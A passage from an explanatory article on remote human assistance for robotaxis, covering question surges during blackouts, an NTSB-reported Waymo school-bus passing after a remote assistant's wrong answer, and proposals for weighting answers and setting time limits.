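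The real situation can be worse, because a stopped car also blocks others. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of the blackout. The order in which assistants answer therefore matters too, since helping the car at the back of a line achieves nothing while the cars ahead are still stopped.

Normal operation would not have revealed the problem in this example. If 1,000 cars each ask for help twice an hour, independently of one another, the assistants receive an average of about 33 questions a minute. Chance alone would almost never push that above 60, and the assistants can answer 140 a minute. In a blackout, the questions are no longer independent, because every car in the area has the same reason to ask within minutes of the others. Floods and closed motorway lanes, which led to the recalls described earlier, could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

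Hiring more assistants is an expensive way to prepare for this. The ten-question case needs 84 people instead of 70, but one question every two minutes of driving would need 250. It costs less to give the whole fleet one answer. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout to tell its cars why the signals are dark, so they send fewer questions. It has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in questions about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner.

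These changes are sensible, but they also give remote assistants fewer chances to catch a car that has misread a junction. Waymo could show that the checks were mostly unnecessary by publishing how often assistants told a car not to cross.

A blackout marker deals only with traffic signals that have lost power. In Insurance Journal (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could put rubble on hundreds of streets at once, and each pile would need a separate response.

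### A wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

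This incident was one of a series. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings of stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), and Waymo had recalled its software in December. The NTSB is also looking at an incident on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more on 25 March. The 12 January case is the one in which the NTSB's report establishes that an assistant answered before the car made its mistake.

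Markey's office makes its best point when it uses the case to question whether cars really reject dangerous advice. A car can check a proposed path against its own sensors, as it did with the cyclist. But when it asks what a scene means, it has no reliable answer of its own to check the reply against. The office also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The assistant was in Michigan, which rules out overseas staffing as the explanation and makes a long network delay unlikely.

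The car could still have given the answer less weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that it was 70% sure the bus was loading, and that assistants answer this question wrongly one time in a hundred. After a "No", the odds that the bus is loading are

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.024

which is a probability of about 2.3%. If a needless wait counts as 1 unit of harm and passing a loading bus as 1,000, the car should drive on only when the probability is below 0.1%. It should therefore stay where it is and ask a second person. A second, independent "No" would bring the probability down to about 0.02%. Two people looking at the same unclear video may make the same mistake, however, so the second assistant should have a different camera view or a later image.

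### What an assistant can and cannot do in time

Remote assistance works best when the car needs help interpreting what is on the road, such as whether cones mean a ramp is closed or whether a carpet is too bulky to drive over. One person can assist dozens of cars, and the handover problems found in the driver experiments mostly disappear because nobody has to take over driving.

A remote assistant cannot help with a sudden obstacle. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, the car had been travelling at 27 km/h and braked by itself, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries. An assistant was still useful after the collision, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb. The car stayed in its lane until a person had dealt with the situation, which is close to what Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash.

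Someone at the scene may also need the car to move immediately. In March 2026, a Waymo car attempting a U-turn blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a video in which a bystander pleads with the car to go, a request that a human driver would probably have understood.

The connection can also fail. Waymo, Zoox, Motional and Nuro all told Markey that their cars can reach a safe state without it, in most cases by pulling over. Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can pull over without help. That objection is fair when the car asked for help because it could not interpret the road. A failed mobile network would also cut off many cars at once, and they would all need somewhere to stop.

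A slow reply can strand a car just as a lost connection can. In San Francisco, cars that requested help at a dark traffic signal waited for a reply, however long it took. A time limit would have helped. After 30 seconds, for example, a car could look for a space at the kerb or, if the junction was clear, cross as it would at a four-way stop. Developers can test this by cutting off remote assistance in a simulated blackout and counting the cars still stopped in a junction ten minutes later.
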